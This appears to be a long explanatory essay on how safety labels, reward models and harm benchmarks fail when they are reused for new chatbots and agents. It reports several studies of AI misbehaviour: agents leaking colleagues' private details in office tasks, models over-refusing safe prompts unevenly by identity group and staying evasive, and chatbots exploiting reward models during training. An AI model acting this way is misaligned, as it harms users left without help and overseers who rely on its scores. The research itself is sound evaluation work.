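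### Who is asking, and why

The context of a chatbot request includes the user's purpose and circumstances. A question about how a poison works may come from a nurse or from someone planning to hurt a relative. An annotator who sees only the question has to imagine who is asking, and different annotators may imagine different people.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) made these circumstances explicit. It drew on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 crowdworkers judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001), but the p-value does not measure how many requests changed their label.

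The summary also reports that, of seven language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the crowdworkers' majority most often, at 89%, and GPT-4o least often, at 78%. If the majority had changed its answer between the two contexts for every request, a model that ignored context would have matched it exactly half the time. The models evidently took some account of context, but Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches, particularly when commercial models judged requests in safe contexts. Training a filter on labels for the bare requests would make this problem worse, because the filter would learn to block a request in both contexts or neither.

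The same advice may help one user and harm another. Putting spare income into shares is ordinary advice for a well-paid user with savings, but risky for one who is behind on the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the user's circumstances affect safety scores. The researchers collected answers to general questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for the user in the profile.

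Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, which the scale describes as safe. The same answers averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users, and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For the medium group, scores dropped by about one point for health advice and changed little for financial advice. A general safety score was therefore close to the result for typical users but understated the risk to those most likely to be hurt.

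The judge in this study was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate its scores against human ratings. They regard the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But o3 rated all the answers, so if it marks down any answer when a profile mentions illness or debt, the same pattern would appear for every model and subject. The direction of the effect is plausible, but doctors and financial advisers need to confirm its size.

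Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, as users might do themselves when they ask for advice. The gap did not close, whether the added facts were those that people said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. To assess whether advice is safe for vulnerable users, the judge apparently needs to know more about them than they are likely to tell the chatbot.

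### From chat answers to agents' actions

Labels made for chat apply to a request or an answer. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may take dozens of steps and can cause harm even if each step looks innocent. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tell a client why a project is late. The agent searches the team's messages, learns that an engineer is being treated for depression, and mentions this in a polite email. The request is legitimate and the email contains no toxic language, so neither a refusal label nor a toxicity label would capture the harm.

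In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues tested agents on simulated office tasks of this kind, where the agents had to pass on essential information while withholding sensitive details. Depending on the model, they violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Refusing these tasks would not solve the problem, because the agent is supposed to send the message. A high refusal rate on harmful chat requests is therefore a poor predictor of these violations.

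A chat refusal rate might be more helpful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the user's goal is itself harmful, but direct evidence is scarce. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks largely omit failures involving tools or several steps of reasoning. A direct test would give many models the same harmful goals, both as chat requests and as agent tasks, and check whether models that refuse more often in chat also carry out fewer of the tasks. Without that comparison, a developer should treat a chat refusal rate as a measure of behaviour in chat only.

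Even a test designed for agents can count inability as safety. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven of which had flawed tasks. In one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. In a safety test, an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails may look the same as one that refuses. To tell them apart, annotators have to read what the agent attempted as well as check the outcome.

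Many agent tests also replace the user with a language model, which adds another change of setting. In an experiment that Caban describes, agents' success rates on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations matched real users less well when those users spoke African American Vernacular English. The experiment measured success, not harm, but a harm label could be just as sensitive to the simulated user's behavior.

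Finally, false alarms accumulate when a developer applies a chat classifier to every step of a task. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of harmless 20-step tasks. Raising the threshold reduces these alarms but makes the classifier more likely to miss real harm. Labelling the whole task avoids the accumulation and lets annotators notice harm spread over several steps, but they then need to know what the user asked for, what the agent had permission to do and who received the result.

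## Reusing preference labels to train and judge other models

The company now wants to make its chatbot's answers safer. Each toxicity label applies to a single text, but developers usually train chatbots on preference labels, which record that an annotator chose one answer to a prompt over another. Collecting preference labels is expensive, so the company downloads a public set. It may then assume that the chosen answers are harmless and that a reward model trained on the labels will correctly score its own chatbot's answers.

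### What a comparison can determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Developers adjust the reward model's scores until they predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of −1 and −2. Both pairs fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same two answers would not favour either pair. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes, adding any constant to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

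Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. In one pair of answers, annotators prefer a refusal with sensible advice to a curt refusal 73% of the time. In another pair, they prefer vague instructions to detailed ones, also 73% of the time. A reward model that scores the preferred answer in each pair 2 and the other answer 1 fits these labels perfectly, but it gives the vague burglary instructions the same score as the sensible refusal. If the company blocks every answer that scores below 1.5, it will allow the vague instructions. This can happen even though the annotators made no mistake, because nobody asked them to compare answers from different pairs.

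Answers to different prompts are even harder to compare, because annotators almost always choose between answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. A reward model will still score any answer to any prompt, but if it ranks an answer about burglary against a travel tip, the ranking reflects how the network generalises rather than anyone's judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers who want to block unsafe answers to add a separate calibration step that turns scores into probabilities.

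A developer can fix the scale by setting one answer's score to zero, if a chain of comparisons links that answer to all the others. The choice of this answer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, as the choice of anchor items does in an invariance test. If the company knows that the curt refusal is harmless and sets its score to zero, and annotators judging only harm prefer it to the vague instructions, the instructions' negative score can be read as a sign of harm. Few public datasets include an answer known to be harmless for every prompt.

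### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is the best-documented case of people reading "chosen" as "harmless". For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to language models and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful part of the dataset, the crowdworkers asked for help and picked the better reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the "chosen" reply in that part is the one they did not pick.

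Bai and colleagues deliberately left harm undefined and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test their training techniques, not prescribe definitions. That was reasonable for an experiment on whether a model can learn people's preferences, but it left later users without a definition to compare with their own. Bai and colleagues also warned that the conversations in the harmlessness data got worse from turn to turn, which was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

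In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the result. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part.

| Category | What the chosen reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
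| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

With about 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only around 1.5 percentage points. The labels are less certain, because the auditors assigned them themselves and only one auditor read each conversation. They also accepted the crowdworkers' view of which requests were harmful, and some of those requests were harmless. One crowdworker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. If the auditors counted direct answers to such questions as harmful, 43.7% overstates the share that could hurt anyone.

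Even so, the audit does not show that the crowdworkers chose badly, because a harmful reply can be the less harmful of two, and a garbled one is better than a racist one. The labels may be largely correct as comparisons even if the chosen replies are poor examples of safe behaviour. This matters for a common training recipe that first teaches the model to imitate the chosen replies, as if every one were worth copying. The recipe then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only the comparison, making each chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

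### What models learned from the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues followed this recipe with three small models: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe.

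| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
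| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmless part clearly taught the models to refuse, but some of the answers that the test counted as safe refusals were expressions of confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur in answers like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. The model had apparently learned to imitate the confused replies that make up nearly half of the chosen ones.

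Refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each identity term in turn into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The prompts were otherwise the same, so the terms must have caused the gap. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part, so the models probably learned to associate some groups with requests to refuse.

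The filtered dataset gives weaker support for this explanation. Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three. Removing prompts at random might have had a similar effect, since it would also leave fewer refusals to learn from. The models were old as well as small. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because they had no earlier safety training that could confound the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the labels but does not measure over-refusal in current chatbots.

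Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper later reported that the assistant trained on this feedback often refused to discuss controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues had already found that a preference model trained mainly for helpfulness or for harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting preferences about the other. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely solved this, and the resulting assistants were much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

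The dataset became better known than these warnings, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models by the time of the audit. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers citing the original work, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a general test of methods for learning preferences, or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually describing reduced helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. The audit suggests that some of this reduction comes from the data, since a model that learns from confused replies will become less helpful without becoming safer.

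### Using a reward model on a different chatbot

Suppose the company finds better labels and downloads a reward model that someone else trained on them. It can use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several answers and the company shows the user the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the company trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers more often.

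In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a benchmark score predicts success at either task. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, it checks only whether a reward model scores the one correct answer higher than three wrong ones, not by how much, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The benchmark predicted how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models select the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

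The result differed for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Its average score across nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with any well-matched reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. But results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. In those cases, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the language model.

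This happened even though the models were related. The mismatched reward models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, like Tulu 3, was built from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's data and training method to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They tested only one starting model, and only reward models that split text into tokens in the same way, so the size of the effect for other models is unknown.

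The contrast with best-of-N sampling probably comes from how hard each method searches for high scores. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a certain kind of bad answer, which the chatbot writes once in 1,000 attempts. A set of 16 answers will include one only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards the chatbot whenever it writes such an answer, so these answers can go from rare to normal.

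An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, each on preferences from a different reward model. They then collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Llama had an Arena score of 1178 before this training. Five of the trained copies scored higher, up to 1216, but four scored slightly lower, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

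Frick and colleagues' results suggest that RewardBench could no longer separate good reward models from very good ones, not that a good score is harmful. The team had picked reward models that were already near the top of the benchmark, and score differences within such a narrow group may be a poor guide to quality. With nine reward models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. The team also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest areas predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weakness.

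A mismatch can also arise when developers train a model directly on preference pairs. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on pairs it had written itself with training it on higher-scoring pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. A lightly trained version of Mistral 7B learned more from the stronger model's answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained extensively, learned more from their own. The company's chatbot is more like these two, so labels for answers it would never write may do little to correct the answers it does write.

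### Right answers for the wrong reasons

More recent evidence suggests why reward models with similar scores can have such different effects. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B using two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests.

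Lai and colleagues then checked the reasons that reward models wrote for their choices. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better answer is sympathetic while the worse one is clinical. A reward model picks the better answer, but its written reason is that bullet points make the answer easier to read. A chatbot trained on such judgements would learn to use bullet points, even though the label is correct. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

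Across the reward models tested, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained chatbot. A stricter score, which required both the right choice and a sound reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Training a reward model on the labels alone could make its reasons worse. On one benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

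The correlations above 0.9 are weaker evidence than they look. They apparently rest on seven reward models, so one collapse like RRM-32B's could produce much of the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. When Gemini itself was tested, its reasons were judged not to match in as few as 1.6% of its correct choices, partly because it was agreeing with its own earlier reasoning. The direct comparison of the two reward models doesn't depend on this judge, and it is enough to show that near-equal benchmark scores can precede opposite results.

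Other recent work also finds that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to its usefulness in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better chatbot. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, whereas answer length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy gives all wrong rankings equal weight, although some do no harm in training and a few even help. Weighting each error by its likely harm usually predicted the chatbot's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

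### Preferences in other populations

The annotators may also differ from the company's users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, all in English, from only 115 annotators. The dataset doesn't show which annotator made each comparison, so people who reuse it cannot reweight annotators' choices or check whether annotators disagreed.

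A reward model that ignores such differences can produce scores that don't match any group's preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that prefers A only 30% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model estimates a difference in scores of 0.41. Fitted separately, the two groups would have differences of 1.39 and −0.85. Like a majority-vote toxicity label, the pooled difference depends on the mix of annotators. It would be zero if the first group made up 40% of annotators instead of 60%.

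Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Like Bai and colleagues, the researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer is, but they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how important different qualities are in a model in general. Nearly everyone considered factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages of 86 to 89. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

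People's general wishes were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. A company therefore cannot replace preference labels with a survey of its users' principles, or assume that the labels reveal those principles. PRISM is also limited as a comparison of countries, because all participants spoke English and usually only one person rated the answers to each prompt. If Brazilians gave lower ratings than Britons, they might have had different preferences or asked harder questions.

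Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by showing the same prompts to everyone. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite sides of a known divide in values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, and a third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

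Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side of both divides. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered a region containing only 41% of people's preference scores. The main analysis left out cases where people chose the model's ordinary answer, so the 41% figure may understate how well the models suited them.

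Such uniform models create a problem that hiring more annotators cannot fix. Developers usually collect preferences by having a model write several answers to a prompt independently. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. A religious user who wants comfort after a death may then have to choose among four secular answers, and the label will record a preference for one of them. When a model was asked to write all four answers together and to represent diverse values in them, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%.

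The choice of answers also determined what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to choose between answers to PRISM's prompts as someone with particular values would. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers hardly moved towards those values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the models were fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers, the judge preferred them to the original about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so this shows that the models could learn the judge's choices, not that people would prefer the outcome. Zhang and colleagues later used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 human comparisons in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

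Differences between countries may be smaller than those within them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) had people who spoke 14 languages choose between morals for five stories. They slightly preferred morals from their own culture, but whether a moral suited the story mattered more. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a blind test of versions of a model adapted to different countries' values. People preferred their country's version to the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, which was not significantly above chance. The test did not offer Indians the Japanese version or Japanese people the Indian one, so some of the preference could be for a model that was better overall, not better suited to their country.

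Individual differences remain even within one country. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers to the same question, both written by a language model. The right answer meets a particular user's wishes, and the rejected answer avoids them. The best reward model picked the right answer 76% of the time. In the main test the reward models had no information about the user, so they could succeed only where that user wanted what most people want, or where the rejected answer was worse in general. Human raters did give the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for helpfulness, about 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9.

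These studies show that preferences about values and style don't transfer automatically, but none of them asked people from different countries which of two answers was more harmful. The company would need its own comparison to know how much judgements of harm differ among its users. It would also have to decide whether to treat any differences as error or as legitimate disagreement, as with toxicity labels.

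### Finding the stage that failed

If the chatbot gets worse after training, the fault may lie in the labels, the reward model or the optimisation, and fixing the wrong one wastes money. For example, a larger reward model will only reproduce bad labels more accurately. The company doesn't need new labels if the old ones are sound and the problem is that it trained for too long.

To check the labels, the company has to look at more than the choices themselves. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate how good an answer is from how carefully annotators read it and what they choose by default. In its model, the log odds of choosing A over B are

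default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

If annotators choose A 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

| Default | Attention | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer, but annotators usually choose A, perhaps because it is longer. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this. The company could swap the order of the answers, make them the same length or give annotators more time, and see whether the choices change. It should also have people judge a sample of chosen answers one at a time, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, to find out whether they are good in their own right.

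A company can detect faults in the reward model by checking it against sound labels. Suppose the reward model matches 75% of held-out choices from the original dataset. Before any training, the company can ask annotators to compare its own chatbot's answers, using the original instructions. If the reward model matches only 60% of these choices, and the new annotators agree with one another as often as the original ones did, the reward model probably does not generalize to the chatbot's answers.

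An optimisation failure appears only during training. The reward model may match people's choices well at first, but as training continues, the chatbot finds answers that the reward model overrates. The reward keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall. Stopping training earlier, or penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, may be enough to prevent this. This fault overlaps with the previous one, since a perfect reward model would leave the chatbot nothing to exploit. A reward model that is good enough to choose among 16 answers may still be too weak to train on.

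Bai and colleagues found a way to detect this without new labels. They split their data in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used one to train the chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This method can find only errors that are peculiar to one half of the data, so it would miss the crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies, which would have been in both.

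They also collected fresh comparisons from their latest chatbot and retrained it roughly once a week. In their tests, crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on a fixed dataset. Collecting fresh comparisons keeps the labeled answers similar to those the current chatbot writes, but if annotators still only choose which of two replies is less harmful, the new labels will not show whether either reply is safe.

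## Reusing harm labels to compare newer models

After retraining its chatbot, the company wants to know whether it is safer than competitors' chatbots. The company could label answers from every chatbot itself, but it is cheaper to download a public benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The benchmark's makers decided which prompts are harmful and what counts as a safe answer, often years earlier, and the company applies those decisions to models the makers never saw.

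### Fixed requests, new models and a new judge

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 requests that break laws or widely held norms. They sorted the requests by form and into seven categories of harm, such as cybercrime and harassment. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are "standard" and ask directly for something harmful. 100 are "contextual" and add background material, such as a voter's profile for a disinformation email. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text.

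The scoring rule depends on the type of request. A model fails a standard or contextual request if it clearly tries to comply, even if it does so badly. Writing a keylogger that doesn't run still counts as a failure, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. A model fails a copyright request only if a separate program finds the protected text in its answer. The largest models failed copyright requests more often, probably because smaller models could not reproduce the text.

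Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models on HarmBench. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which began with 24 models and listed 87 by June 2026, uses the same requests but grades the answers differently. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, replaced HarmBench's classifiers with two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged their ratings. They rejected other judges partly because those models refused to grade harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one weak model's answers. The leaderboard then averages the HarmBench score with those of four other benchmarks.

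The requests and their categories have not changed since 2024, so the leaderboard cannot detect a kind of harm that nobody listed then. This limitation is common. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks that their makers defined in advance.

### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the highest level reached and the differences between them are within the margin of error. They measure saturation with an index,

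exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, the best model passes 99% and the fifth-best passes 97%. The index is 0.81, which they class as high. If the fifth-best model passes only 90%, the index falls to 0.20.

These values depend on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of prompts (20 instead of 400, for example), so that very large benchmarks don't look far less saturated than others. With all 400 prompts, the index in the first example would be 0.02. They found that nearly half of 60 general benchmarks were saturated, but when they used the full number of prompts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed much less. Older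 benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test prompts private made little difference.

Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that their top models' high scores might indicate saturation. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, checked this using HELM Safety's results for 81 models, the newest from November 2025. Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks might measure what they call "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a database entry based on the same 81 models, also marks that benchmark as saturated. Of the four, only HarmBench, averaging 67%, still separated the models well.

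Saturated benchmarks do little to distinguish models, and including them in an average makes the comparison look broader than it is. Suppose two models both score 0.95 on the three saturated benchmarks, but one scores 0.90 on HarmBench and the other 0.60. Their averages are 0.94 and 0.86, and a reader may think that one model was safer on all four benchmarks, although the whole gap comes from HarmBench.

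Saturation also does not show that the models are safe. HarmBench's simple prompts had become too easy, but scores fell by about a quarter on average when Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a version with text added to each prompt to get around the models' safeguards.

### Testing HarmBench for a single tendency to refuse

HarmBench largely determines how HELM Safety ranks models on refusal, so the HarmBench score needs to measure refusal. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single underlying tendency could explain which models passed which of 398 HarmBench requests. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. They hid a random fifth of the results, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden results.

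Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the IRT model gave to the observed outcome. Lower values are better. The last column of the table shows each log-loss converted back into a typical probability.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three factors: standard, contextual and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
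| Seven factors: HarmBench's categories of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor model because it predicts almost as well as the seven-factor one with fewer parameters. It also beat the one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every result would give a log-loss of about 0.63, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53% for the actual result. Most of the improvement over that baseline comes from the one-dimensional model, which uses only how hard each request is and how each model does overall, and the extra factors add the rest.

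The copyright requests differed most from the others. The copyright factor correlated at only 0.45 with the standard factor and 0.60 with the contextual one, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that has never seen a novel may therefore pass a request to reproduce it, even if the model has no inclination to refuse. The change of instrument may also matter, because HELM Safety's judges rate the copyright answers, whereas the original benchmark compared the answers with the protected texts.

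When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright requests, separating standard from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the comparison used a version of the one-dimensional model that had done much worse than the best version on the full data. A better version might have eliminated the gain. There is strong evidence that copyright requests measure something different, but only weak evidence for also separating standard from contextual requests.

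### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models

As a second check on whether one tendency explains the results, Stewart and colleagues tested each request for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and matching the models on overall refusal ability. The two companies' models differed significantly on 13 requests, but on only one when the models were matched separately within the standard, contextual and copyright requests.

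An invented pair of models shows how this can happen.

| Requests | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 180 of 199 | 170 of 199 |
| Contextual | 90 of 99 | 70 of 99 |
| Copyright | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All | 320 of 398 | 320 of 398 |

Suppose one developer's models all resemble A and another's all resemble B. The two groups look equally safe when the analyst matches models on the total, so the test flags contextual requests on which A does better and copyright requests on which B does better. If the analyst matches on contextual requests alone, A is compared with models that pass about as many of them rather than with B, and the flags disappear.

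The second developer's models still comply with 20 more harmful contextual requests than the first developer's. Matching on contextual ability treats this gap as a difference in ability, which DIF tests are designed to exclude. The drop from 13 flags to one would therefore be expected if the total score mixed different behaviours, but also if the developers really differed in how well their models handle each type of request. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out the second explanation.

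The test could also have missed differences within each type. The 11 Anthropic models were divided among three ability bands, with fewer than four per band on average, and Stewart and colleagues used a strict threshold to limit false alarms across all the requests. With a looser threshold for each request, the test still flagged 50 of the 398 after matching within types, compared with about 20 expected by chance. When they matched within categories of harm instead, two cybercrime requests remained flagged under the strict threshold. However, models from one developer are related, which can make the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is.

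Groups of models can differ in average safety without the strict test flagging any requests. It flagged none between models available only through their developers' services, which passed 78% of requests, and models with downloadable weights, which passed 51%. All these results depend on HELM Safety's judges, because Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the audit with HarmBench's original classifiers.

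### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, asked a similar question about whole benchmarks. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks, but their finding about what the benchmarks measure is based on 134 models. Only 169 had answers on all eight, and a judge failed to score at least one answer from 35 of those. If judges fail more often on very harmful answers, as Kaiyom and colleagues found with Claude, those 35 models may be less safe than the rest.

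Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and analysed how the abilities correlated. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, at the opposite end, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
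| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

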